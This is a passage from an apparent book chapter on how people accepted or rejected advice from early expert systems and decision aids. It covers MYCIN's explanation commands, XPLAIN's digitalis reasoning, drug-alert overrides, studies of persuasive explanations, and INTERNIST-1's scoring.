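Many expert systems asked the user for a series of facts before reaching a conclusion, whereas a forecast arrives complete. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians use such a system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program chose each test, and the technician carried it out and entered the result. Woods had criticised this arrangement, in which the person works as the machine's data gatherer.

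Sessions often did not go as the designers had planned. Some instructions were too vague to follow without knowing the device, technicians made mistakes they had to undo, and the program did not cover some conditions. A technician who only answered the questions could not tell when the questioning had gone wrong, because each question looked as reasonable as the last. Technicians who kept their own idea of what was wrong with the device got better results than those who followed passively. They could see that a question made no sense, go back to the entry that had caused it, or work out what a vague instruction must mean.

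These technicians diagnosed the fault themselves while the program worked and used their own diagnosis to guide it, rather than accepting its answer or redoing the decision afterward. This saves less work than the designers had hoped, because the technician still has to know how to find the fault. The active technicians may also have been more skilled to begin with, so telling a novice to be more active might not help much.

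### Did the advice help the surgeons?

In the Leeds trial of 1971, the surgeons never saw the program's diagnoses. Adams and colleagues later gave the abdominal pain program to more than 250 doctors in eight centres and compared the results with a baseline period. The doctors used the program for about three-quarters of the patients they could have. The accuracy of the initial diagnosis rose from 45.6 to 65.3 percent. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent, and unnecessary operations fell by almost half.

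Few decision aids of the period had evidence like that, from thousands of real patients. But besides the advice, the doctors got a structured form to fill in for each patient and feedback on how their diagnoses had turned out. Each of the three could improve diagnosis in a different way.

The form requires a junior doctor to ask whether the pain has moved and check whether the abdomen is tender, using agreed definitions. A doctor who would have forgotten to ask may now reach the diagnosis without the computer's Bayesian calculation. This benefit should appear as soon as the forms arrive, even if nobody reads the printout. Feedback should work more slowly, as doctors learn which of their habits lead to mistakes, and some of the improvement should remain if someone takes the computer away. The computer's advice can help only when it changes a doctor's mind.

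A before-and-after comparison adds all three effects together, along with anything else that changed in those hospitals. To separate them, researchers need one group of doctors with forms only, a second with forms and feedback, and a third with the program's diagnoses as well. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the advice. The rise of nearly 20 points is therefore good evidence for installing the whole package, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the computer or just print the forms would need the separate figures.

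Parkes (2010), in *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, asked 122 people with little experience of insolvency whether a struggling company should close or carry on trading. Three specialists had all said that it should close. Participants read the case and decided, then answered a decision aid's questions, received a recommendation and decided again. Some used a version that suggested answers to intermediate questions, such as whether there would be enough money to pay the insolvency practitioner. The aid was more likely to give them the specialists' answer, and participants who adopted that answer made better decisions, as judged against the specialists' view.

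However, the aid's recommendation depended on how the participant answered its questions. Someone who answered pessimistically would be advised to close the company, but might have decided to close it just from answering the questions. In this experiment, as in the hospitals, the questions may account for some of the effect attributed to the recommendation. All the participants also judged the same case, so an aid that pushed everyone towards closure would have looked just as good.

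### Overridden drug alerts

Hospital prescribing systems give rule-based advice on a much larger scale. They warn doctors who prescribe two drugs that interact or a dose above a set limit. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, and the system records which. In many hospitals, doctors override most of these alerts, but the override rate alone can't show that doctors are averse to algorithms or careless.

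Two hospitals can have the same override rate even if doctors at one are much better at telling dangerous prescriptions from harmless ones. In a hypothetical month, each hospital's system issues 1,000 alerts, 60 of them for prescriptions that should change, and doctors override 900, or 90 percent. Doctors at the first hospital change 54 of the 60 dangerous prescriptions and 46 harmless ones, so 6 dangerous prescriptions remain. Doctors at the second accept one alert in ten whether or not it matters. They change 6 dangerous prescriptions and 94 harmless ones, so 54 dangerous prescriptions remain.

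The override rate also depends on what the rules flag. If the first hospital switches off 500 pointless alerts that its doctors always overrode, the rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, though no prescription changes. A patient who has taken the same two drugs safely for years may trigger the same warning at every renewal. And if a doctor keeps both drugs but orders a blood test to watch for the interaction, the system records an override even though the doctor took the warning seriously.

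High override rates can still be harmful. When 94 alerts in 100 don't matter, a busy doctor may start dismissing them all unread, including the six that do. Someone has to review individual cases to tell justified overrides from reflexive ones. The patient's outcome isn't enough to judge by, because if an interaction harms one patient in 50, 49 of every 50 overrides will seem to have been right.

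### What favoured acceptance and what favoured rejection

When a suggestion arrived before people had looked into the problem, it influenced what they examined next. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith (1997) reports the same effect in a study that added 27 airline dispatchers to the 30 pilots. An early suggestion influenced both how participants assessed the situation and which route they chose, so a poor suggestion could lead them to a poor decision.

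People also accepted advice more often when alternatives were hard to find. In the flight-planning experiment, the suggestions had the clearest effect in the first two cases, which had a very large number of possible routes. In the fourth, the pilots had only about three sensible options, and their choices differed little between versions. The students with the joystick had less attention to spare than the pilots, and the computer offered to do one of their tasks for them.

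Whether people kept following the advice also depended strongly on whether they noticed the program's mistakes. A student who followed a wrong prompt without looking at the gauges had no reason to suspect an error, and so no reason to check the next prompt. In the forecasting experiments, people turned against the model when the researchers showed them how far off its forecasts had been.

People rejected advice more often when they had a judgment of their own that they valued. Regular forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and people who were paid for accuracy abandoned a rule that would have earned them more. But Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' flying experience and their performance. People were also less willing to use answers they couldn't change, but many became willing when they could change them slightly.

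These comparisons are between studies with different tasks and participants, so they are less reliable than a single experiment that varied each condition in turn. The researchers' choice of cases also determined which mistake could appear. Skitka planted wrong prompts among correct ones and counted how many people followed them. Arkes and colleagues gave people a rule that outperformed them and compared the scores. Someone who accepted all advice would have followed every wrong prompt in Skitka's study but beaten the average participant in Arkes's.

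## Whether explanations helped users judge advice

People who built expert systems hoped that explanations would help users decide which advice to accept. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, write that without explanations users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate to accept even a right one. An explanation that solves both problems helps users tell right advice from wrong, but one that only reduces hesitation leads them to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

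For a long time, few people tested whether explanations helped users judge advice. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, observed that ever since MYCIN, people had assumed that such programs must provide explanations, and had worked on producing them without a theory to justify their use. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, noted that there was still little empirical evidence that explanations influenced users' confidence in advice or their acceptance of it, and ran an experiment to test this.

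### MYCIN's RULE, WHY and HOW

MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could draw a conclusion about identity. It then tried to establish each rule's conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor, so each question it asked was meant to establish a condition of a particular rule.

To help with debugging, Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's builders, added the first command for displaying that rule. The command, RULE, showed the current rule in LISP, the team's programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team noticed at its weekly meetings that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor, so they wrote a translator. This was manageable because they had built all the rules from 60 basic expressions, each of which needed only one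 English template. When the first journal article about MYCIN appeared in 1973, the translated rule was the only explanation the system could give.

Randall Davis then turned the RULE command into WHY and added a second command, HOW. WHY traces up from the current question to the goal the program is pursuing, and HOW traces down from a conclusion to the rules and facts that produced it. Both use a record of the session that places each goal below the rule that made it necessary.

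Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a session in which MYCIN is trying to identify an organism from a blood culture. Its fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037, with the conditions it has already established separated from the one it still needs:

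- **Established:** the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), it is shaped like a rod, and it is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.
- **Still needed:** the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.
- **Conclusion:** there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. There is also weak evidence (0.1) for a different organism, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

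The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN moves up a level and explains that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. The doctor then asks HOW the program concluded that the organism is facultative. Rule 027 gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8, and gave 0.2 to the alternative that the organism can't grow in oxygen. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

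If the laboratory reported a gram-positive organism and the doctor mistyped it at question 11, the doctor can see the mistake with WHY and trace it back to the entry with HOW. The surgeon in Leeds who read "appendicitis, 0.90" had no such way to trace a misrecorded finding.

The doctor can also see which condition most weakens the conclusion. The 0.8 in Rule 037 applies in full only when the rule's conditions are certain. MYCIN treated a set of conditions as only as certain as the least certain one, and multiplied that certainty by the rule's own figure. Here the certainty that the organism needs oxygen is only 0.8, so even if everything else is certain, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A laboratory test that confirmed the need for oxygen would raise this to 0.8.

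After the consultation, the doctor could type questions in English, including why MYCIN had not reached some other conclusion. To answer that question, the program looked up the rules that could have led to the other conclusion and reported why they had not applied. For example, one rule for *Neisseria* did not apply because it requires a round, gram-negative organism, and the organism in this case was a rod.

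The builders later reported that the program did not keep track of the conversation, so every question had to stand alone. They also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the doctor already knew. Lacave and Díez add that when many rules were linked, it was hard to get a coherent argument out of them.

The builders eventually listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They wrote that doctors have to understand advice well enough to take responsibility for acting on it. But they also expected that people who found the program's reasoning sensible in a few test cases would be more likely to trust its conclusions in new ones. That general trust in the program may be deserved, but it doesn't help anyone recognize a new case in which the program is wrong.

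### What physicians asked for

The builders had assumed from early on, partly under the influence of Gorry's 1973 paper, that doctors would want reasons. A survey later supported them. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are the top three and the bottom three:

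| The program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The doctors surveyed weren't given a choice between explanation and accuracy, so the results don't show that they preferred explanation. The two statements about accuracy describe a perfect program, and a doctor who thinks that no consultant is perfect will rate them low. None of the 15 statements is about whether the program should be as accurate as a specialist. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that performs like a human expert, provided it could also explain itself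 and was easy to work with. They also wrote that physicians would clearly reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate, but this goes beyond the evidence because nobody in the survey was given such a program.

The sample also leaned towards people with an interest in the subject. Of the 146 people, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing, taught by researchers who were building these programs. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated local physicians, out of 149 who received the form, a response rate of 41 percent. Teach and Shortliffe say there is no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently, but a footnote on the previous page is sounder in saying that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians.

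Another chapter of the same book, on MYCIN's explanation research, describes this as a survey of 200 physicians. The total is only 175 even with the 29 non-physicians at the tutorial who filled in a form, so 146 is the number of physicians to use.

None of this shows what doctors would do with an explanation. The pilots in the simulated engine fire did not do what they later said a pilot should do. Doctors who ask for explanations may likewise not read them, or may read them and be no better at spotting bad advice.

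### Rules without reasons

William Clancey tried to teach medical students MYCIN's rules with a program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he writes that MYCIN's explanation commands could do surprisingly little for a student. They could display any rule, but not the reason for believing it.

His simplest example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and makes the child's permanent teeth come through blackened, which is undesirable. MYCIN could give good advice in ordinary cases without this reasoning, so its developers had not included it.

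Suppose a child has an infection that may be fatal and that tetracycline would treat. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent blackened teeth can see that saving the child's life matters more, and prescribe the drug. Given only the rule and the child's age, a doctor can confirm that the rule applies. The trace is complete and correct, but it doesn't help the doctor decide whether to make an exception.

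Clancey also describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that people were normally exposed to by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. These patients had not been there, but unusual winds had carried the organism to them. Someone who understands that travel matters only because it exposes people to the organism can make sense of these cases, while someone relying on a rule that only checks for travel would be misled.

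Sometimes a trace was misleading as well as incomplete. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order they had been entered, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason. A doctor following the questions could reasonably suppose that the program now rated an alcohol-related cause as more likely. If the doctor then asked WHY, the program would display the rule about alcoholics, which would seem to confirm this.

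In another session, the doctor keeps asking why MYCIN needs to know whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. MYCIN uses the answer to decide whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. It uses that to decide whether the patient has been taking steroids, which would point to certain bacteria as the cause of the meningitis. Each step is a real rule, but a doctor would rather ask about the steroids. The chain also doesn't explain that steroids matter because they make it harder for the body to control bacteria that normally live in it harmlessly.

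Adding the reasons is hard. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or took so long to come up with a rationale that they clearly hadn't been using it. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey dealt with this by connecting each rule to something the listener already knows. He wrote a program that restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, reaches the site, multiplies and causes symptoms.

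An explanation that connects with what people know will satisfy them even if it is false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacteria because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has discredited that account, but the rule works, and Clancey still recommends the account as a way to remember it. A satisfying but false explanation is fine for a student learning a sound rule, but it is worse than no explanation for a doctor trying to decide whether a rule is sound.

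### Reasons for a dose of digitalis

William Swartout, at MIT, tried to build the missing reasons into a program from the start. The drug digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too high a dose is poisonous, and some patients are much more sensitive to it than others. MIT already had a program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, that recommended doses and could describe its own steps. When checking calcium, for example, it reported that if the level was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons for reduction. Otherwise, it set the factor to 1.00.

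*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) points out that half of this is bookkeeping, which a doctor would find more confusing than helpful. The medical reason is missing. The programmer used it when writing the program, but the program runs without it, just as someone can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which the program could have explained. Some were unsure what one of the program's questions meant, such as whether steadily bad kidney function counts as "stable". One asked why the dose should be lowered temporarily. The adjustment was right because the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could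 not explain this.

Swartout's new system, XPLAIN, wrote the dosing program itself and kept a record of how it had done so. It worked in four steps:

1. Swartout supplied facts about causes. Low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm. High calcium does the same, and so does digitalis.
2. He supplied a general principle: if some finding causes a danger that the drug also causes, give less of the drug when the finding is present.
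3. XPLAIN matched the principle against the facts. It found two matches, low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a piece of program for each.
4. When a doctor asked why the program wanted the potassium level, XPLAIN looked up the principle and the facts behind that piece of program and put them into English.

The old program answered that sort of question by saying that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking one. XPLAIN answered that low potassium and digitalis both push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm, so it reduces the dose if potassium is low. Unlike the old answer, this lets a doctor who is already correcting the potassium see that the reduction will soon be unnecessary.

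The thyroid example is an even stronger argument for stating reasons. The old program cut the dose to 0.67 of normal for patients with myxedema, a severe lack of thyroid hormone, and its trace reported the cut accurately. Swartout came to think that thyroid function and old age did not belong on the list, because they mainly slow how fast the kidneys remove the drug and don't make the heart more sensitive to it. If a program has already lowered the dose for poor kidneys, cutting it again for these reasons may count the same problem twice. Nobody could find that mistake by reading "I set the factor of reduction to 0.67", but a doctor who read "because a lack of thyroid hormone makes the heart more sensitive" would at least have a medical claim to disagree with.

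XPLAIN's justifications are limited as a check on its advice because both come from the same facts. If someone enters a false causal claim, the system will write a program that gives the wrong dose and will justify that dose fluently. A specialist might notice the false claim, but a junior doctor who consults the program because they don't know the pharmacology may well find it convincing.

In 2004 Lacave and Díez wrote that developers seldom used explanation methods in real applications, and that most expert systems at the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

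### More acceptance or better judgment

Counting how much advice people accept can't show whether an explanation helped them judge it. In the earlier example, the aid is right 70 percent of the time, and the user is right 40 percent of the time after rejecting its advice. Suppose the aid comes with one of two kinds of explanation. The figures are invented and apply to 100 pieces of advice, 70 of them correct.

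| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Right answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 49 | 9 | 58 | 65.8 |
| Explanation that persuades | 63 | 21 | 84 | 69.4 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 63 | 3 | 66 | 76.6 |

A researcher who measured acceptance would rate the persuasive explanation much higher, although the other one leads to seven more right answers. Persuasion does raise the user's score from 65.8 to 69.4, because this user is less accurate than the aid and should accept its advice more often. But it only moves the user towards the 70 they would get by accepting everything. On unusual cases in which the aid is right only 30 percent of the time, the same explanation would lower the user's score from about 44 to 37.

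Ye and Johnson's experiment measured the first kind of effect. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that diagnosed problems in audits and gave three kinds of explanation. For MYCIN's steroids rule, a *trace* would be "the patient is taking steroids, so consider *E. coli*". A *justification* would add that steroids weaken the body's control of its own bacteria. A *strategy* explanation would describe the overall plan, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications had the largest effect.

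Clancey and Swartout had thought that MYCIN and the old digitalis program lacked justification, and the result suggests that users do respond to it. But Ye and Johnson measured changes in auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. To learn whether justifications improve judgment, they would also have needed to give auditors wrong conclusions with equally plausible justifications and count how many the auditors rejected. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where important decisions are hard to verify. A persuasive but wrong explanation would also do the most damage in those fields, because no one would discover the error.

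Later writers have often treated users' acceptance of advice as a benefit in itself. In *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, Darlington (2008) argues that medical systems should explain their recommendations because users are then more likely to follow them. Darlington also cites research in which explanations improved performance, which is a better argument because greater adherence is undesirable when a system recommends the wrong drug.

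### Confident reasons for made-up share prices

Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, studied the wording of explanations. They gave 116 business students in Ankara 30 graphs of weekly share prices. Each graph came with a forecast for the following week, a range intended to contain the price 95 percent of the time, and an explanation. The students could keep or change the forecast and the range. Each student's explanations were either all short (about a line) or all long (four to five lines), and either all confident ("certainly", "strongly believe") or all tentative ("may have", "seems").

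Gönül and colleagues expected long explanations and confident ones to persuade more. Neither did so reliably. Students changed between 41 and 45 percent of the single-figure forecasts whichever explanation they had, and the differences were well within chance. With the ranges there was a small effect of the combination:

| Explanation | Ranges changed | Average change in width |
|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 50.7% | 15.9% |
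| Short, confident | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, tentative | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Long, confident | 54.2% | 13.7% |

Gönül and colleagues say in their abstract that long, confident explanations are more effective. The size of the students' changes supports this, but the students left the most ranges unchanged when the explanation was short and tentative. All four groups received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none. For that comparison, Gönül and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting study by Lawrence and others, in which either a technical or a managerial explanation increased acceptance.

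The more interesting result came from 47 students who also rated each explanation.

| Student's rating of the explanation | Forecasts changed | Average error of final forecast | Final range contained the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 26.6% | 71.8% |
| No real value | 41.3% | 19.8% | 80.4% |
| Helpful | 26.9% | 16.0% | 84.8% |

Students left more forecasts unchanged when they found the explanation helpful, and their final forecasts were also more accurate. They seemed to be judging the advice well, and Gönül and colleagues concluded that an explanation's information value matters, not its length or confidence, but there are two reasons to doubt this interpretation.

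The causation could run the other way. A student who already agrees with a forecast will tend to find its explanation helpful and leave the forecast alone. If students mostly made good forecasts worse by changing them, the forecasts they left alone would come out more accurate even if the explanations had told them nothing. Knowing how accurate the original forecasts were in each row would help. If the "helpful" explanations went with forecasts that were better to begin with, the students were telling good advice from bad.

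The other is that the reasons weren't true. One explanation attributes a rise in price to a new government subsidy announced in week 20, and predicts a fall because the rise was excessive. But there was no subsidy and no company. The researchers had generated the prices by adding random variation to a trend, and the forecasts with a standard smoothing formula. A student could check on the graph that the price had risen since week 20, but nothing else in the explanation was related to how the forecast was made. So the explanations could affect students' willingness to accept a forecast, but could hardly help them work out which forecasts were good. The students still rated the explanations, on average, as somewhat helpful.

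### A diagnosis with a probability attached

A program can state its confidence as a number, which is more precise than confident wording. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, Salvador and Sundstrom (1994) trained people to diagnose faults in a communications network, then gave them an automated system's diagnoses to accept or reject. Each diagnosis came with a probability, and participants could look at data about the network before deciding. When the stated probability was high, they examined less of the data and accepted more diagnoses, and therefore more wrong ones.

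This may or may not have been a mistake. Suppose that the system gives 100 diagnoses with a stated probability of 90 percent and 100 with 60 percent, and that these probabilities are accurate. A user who looks only at the probability accepts 90 of the first group and 50 of the second. The user then accepts 111 of the 150 correct diagnoses (74 percent) and 29 of the 50 wrong ones (58 percent), and so distinguishes somewhat between correct and wrong diagnoses using the probability alone.

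Now suppose that the system is right 75 percent of the time whatever figure it displays. The same user then accepts 70 percent of the correct diagnoses and 70 percent of the wrong ones, and so does not distinguish between them. The user behaves the same way in both cases, so only someone who knows the system's record can tell whether that behaviour is sensible.

Even when the probabilities are accurate, ten of every 100 diagnoses rated at 90 percent are wrong, and users can't tell from the probability which ten. The network data might help, but people had stopped looking at them. Whether checking the data is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with the time the user saves by not checking.

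Explanations that a user has to ask for, like MYCIN's, have a similar problem. Gönül and colleagues note that people typically demand an explanation when advice doesn't match what they expected, and earlier research they cite suggests that people ask only when the benefit seems worth the mental effort. So a surgeon who expects appendicitis will want to know why if the system's answer is "gallbladder", but will probably operate without asking if the answer is "appendicitis". If the surgeon and the system are both wrong, the surgeon won't see the explanation that might have revealed the mistake.

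### Knowing how the program works

Users can also learn about a program in advance instead of asking about each answer. Psychologists call a person's working knowledge of a system a mental model. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps the person predict what the system will do and understand its limits.

In an experiment Paul Lehner and Deborah Zirk published in 1987, people who had a good mental model of an expert system performed better with it, especially when the program approached the problem differently than they did. The joint performance of person and program is closer to what a hospital or firm wants to know than a count of acceptances. But it doesn't directly measure how well users tell good advice from bad, because someone who understands a program may also enter better data and so get better advice.

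Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989), in *User Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, instead asked subjects to explain why a simulated expert system had recommended what it did. The subjects were Air Force staff who choose targets for air strikes, and the system ranked targets using values that changed with the situation and with how far ahead it was planning. This task tests whether people understand the program, but not whether they know when to overrule it, since someone may be able to give the program's reasons without ever asking whether they suit the case.

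The most useful thing to know about a program may be what it leaves out. A surgeon who knows that the Leeds program's seven categories don't include a bleeding ovarian cyst needs no explanation to reject "appendicitis" for a patient with signs of one. An explanation might even make things worse, because the program could truthfully list pain and tenderness in the lower right abdomen as its reasons, and both would be good reasons for choosing appendicitis out of the seven.

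## Systems that responded to the user's own plan or assumptions

When a program explains an answer it has already chosen, the user must still accept or reject that answer. Some designers had the user contribute to the decision first. The user could change an assumption, ask a narrow question or enter a complete plan, and the program worked out the consequences or commented on the user's input.

### Changing the assumptions

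When a user asks a what-if question, the program solves the problem again with a different assumption. The manager of the workshop that makes desks and cabinets had planned to make only desks, but the program recommended three batches of desks and one and a half of cabinets. The manager can now try out some facts that the model leaves out:

| Question | Best plan | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 batches of desks, 1.5 of cabinets | £21,000 |
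| What if a breakdown cuts machine time from 24 hours to 18? | 1.5 of desks, 2.25 of cabinets | £16,500 |
| What if a customer needs at least two batches of cabinets? | 2 of desks, 2 of cabinets | £18,000 |
| What if we can only make whole batches? | 4 of desks, none of cabinets | £20,000 |

The last row is the manager's original plan. It had seemed £1,000 worse than the program's plan only because the program assumed that the workshop could make half a batch. The manager has found this flaw without redoing the calculation by hand or overriding the program on a hunch. The customer's order reduces profit by £3,000, which the manager can weigh against the consequences of letting the customer down. The manager could have used the dual prices to work out the effect of the breakdown, but not the effect of requiring whole batches.

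The program does the calculation, which follows a procedure someone can write down, and the manager decides which assumptions to doubt. This division of work suits the decisions that Gorry and Scott Morton described in 1971 as partly structured.

*Sensitivity analysis* is a more systematic version, in which the program varies an assumption to find out when its recommendation changes. Varying one assumption at a time can miss a combination that matters. For example, the recommended mix is still the best plan if a batch of desks earns £5,500 instead of £5,000, or if a batch of cabinets earns £3,500 instead of £4,000. But if both figures change, the mix earns £21,750 and making only desks earns £22,000. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten assumptions with three possible values each give 59,049 cases. The manager also has to think of the right question, and may not think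 to ask about a strike.

John Little, a management scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened his 1970 paper *Models and Managers* by complaining that managers practically never used management science models. He proposed a *decision calculus*, a model built around the manager's own judgments. It had to cover the important issues while being simple, hard to force into absurd answers, and easy to control, update and communicate with.

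His example was an advertising budget. The manager states how much advertising would keep the brand's market share where it is, and then estimates the share with no advertising, with as much as could possibly help, and with 50 percent more than the maintenance level. The model fits a curve through the answers. Suppose the share is now 20 percent, and the manager's three estimates are 10, 35 and 25 percent. If *a* is the budget as a multiple of the maintenance level, the curve is

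share = 10 + 25a²/(1.5 + a²).

Doubling the budget would therefore raise the share to 28.2 percent. If the maintenance budget is £1 million and each percentage point of share is worth £200,000, the extra million brings in about £1.6 million. But the manager may be unsure how much 50 percent more advertising would help. If it would raise the share only to 23 percent, the refitted curve gives 25.1 percent for a doubled budget, which barely covers the extra £1 million. The manager now knows that the decision depends on this guess, and can test it in one region before spending the money everywhere.

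Little wanted managers to be able to get almost any output from a model by setting the inputs. He knew they could use this to justify a conclusion they had already reached, but he thought most would gladly use objective data where it existed, and that they should stay in control where it didn't. He was probably right that control encourages use, since people in later experiments were much more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust its answers slightly. But a manager who wants a bigger budget can keep raising the estimates until the model supports one. What-if analysis shows what follows from an assumption, so someone still has to check whether the assumption is true.

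Arthur Geoffrion worried that no one might be able to explain the best plan found by a large planning model. In *The Purpose of Mathematical Programming Is Insight, Not Numbers* (1976), he recommended building a second model, simple enough to solve by hand, and using it to predict how the large one would behave. The planner then runs the large model to check the prediction.

His example was a firm choosing its warehouses, and a simplified version shows how the method works. Each warehouse costs F a year to run, so n of them cost nF. With more warehouses, each serves a smaller area, and the average delivery distance falls in proportion to the square root of n. If deliveries from a single warehouse would cost D a year, the total is

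nF + D/√n,

which is lowest when n = (D/2F)^(2/3). If F is £100,000 and D is £1.6 million, the best number is four, at a total cost of £1.2 million. Three or five would cost only 1 to 2 percent more. A manager who has a good local reason to keep a fifth warehouse can therefore do so cheaply, although the large model's output might give only the number four. If delivery costs doubled, the best number would rise to six. And if the large model recommended twelve after a small change in fuel prices, the manager would have grounds to suspect a mistake in the data.

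### A consultation with INTERNIST-1

The workshop's model has only a few inputs, and the manager understands all of them. By 1982, INTERNIST-1, the diagnostic program for general internal medicine, accepted about 3,550 findings as inputs and held profiles of more than 500 diseases in which they could occur. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how volunteers at the University of Pittsburgh built the profiles under Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician. For each disease, a volunteer read 50 to 250 articles, which usually took two to four weeks of full-time work, and listed a finding only if two separate groups had reported it.

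Each finding in a profile had two numbers. Its *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should suspect the disease. Its *frequency*, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease have the finding. The program converted these into points. The table applies its scoring to part of the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking:

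| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency | Points if present | Points if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | 2 | 4 | +10 | −15 |
| Tenderness in the upper right abdomen | 2 | 4 | +10 | −15 |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 | +4 | −7 |
| Fever | 0 | 4 | +1 | −15 |
| Mallory bodies (protein clumps) in a liver sample | 3 | 3 | +20 | −7 |

Fever shows why the program needed both numbers. Many diseases cause fever, so a fever is hardly any evidence for alcoholic hepatitis. But most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, so not having one counts against the diagnosis.

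A third number, the *import*, measured how much a finding needed explaining, regardless of the disease. A disease lost between 2 and 40 points, depending on the import, for each of the patient's findings that it did not explain. For a patient with alcoholism, tenderness and jaundice but no fever, whose liver has not been sampled, alcoholic hepatitis scores 10 + 10 + 4 − 15 = 9. If the patient also has a finding of import 3 that alcoholic hepatitis doesn't explain, the score falls by 10 to −1.

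A negative total didn't matter, because the program looked only at the gaps between rival diseases. It treated two diseases as rivals if one explained every finding that the other did. If each explained something that the other did not, the patient might have both. The program accepted the leading disease once it was 90 points ahead of its closest rival, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in no other disease. Otherwise it chose its next questions according to the gaps. If the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it looked for evidence to confirm the leader. If five or more diseases, counting the leader, were within 45 points of the top score, it asked about common findings whose absence would rule some of them out. If there were two to four, it asked about whatever would separate them most.

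In the sample session that Miller and colleagues published in 1982, the doctor began by typing 50 findings the patient had and 15 the patient did not have, all in the program's vocabulary. The program concentrated on two liver diseases and started asking about fats in the blood. Whenever it accepted a diagnosis, it set aside every finding the diagnosis could explain and started again on the rest. It could not withdraw a diagnosis that later evidence contradicted. Translating the case into the program's terms, entering it and waiting for the result typically took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes.

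The same paper reports a test on 19 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1969. The patients had 43 major diagnoses in total. The program identified 25, the doctors who treated the patients identified 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal identified 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, compared with 13 for each group of doctors. The results are impressive for simple scoring, but the researchers used only cases whose major diagnoses were all in the program's profiles. They judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

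The program's most common failure was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. For example, one patient had low blood potassium and a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, but the program's profile of the disorder didn't separate predisposing factors from effects. The program therefore treated the low potassium as explained and didn't look for its cause. A doctor might well have noticed the error, but that wouldn't have given them a way to make the program reconsider.

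### Direct questions and the "Greek Oracle"

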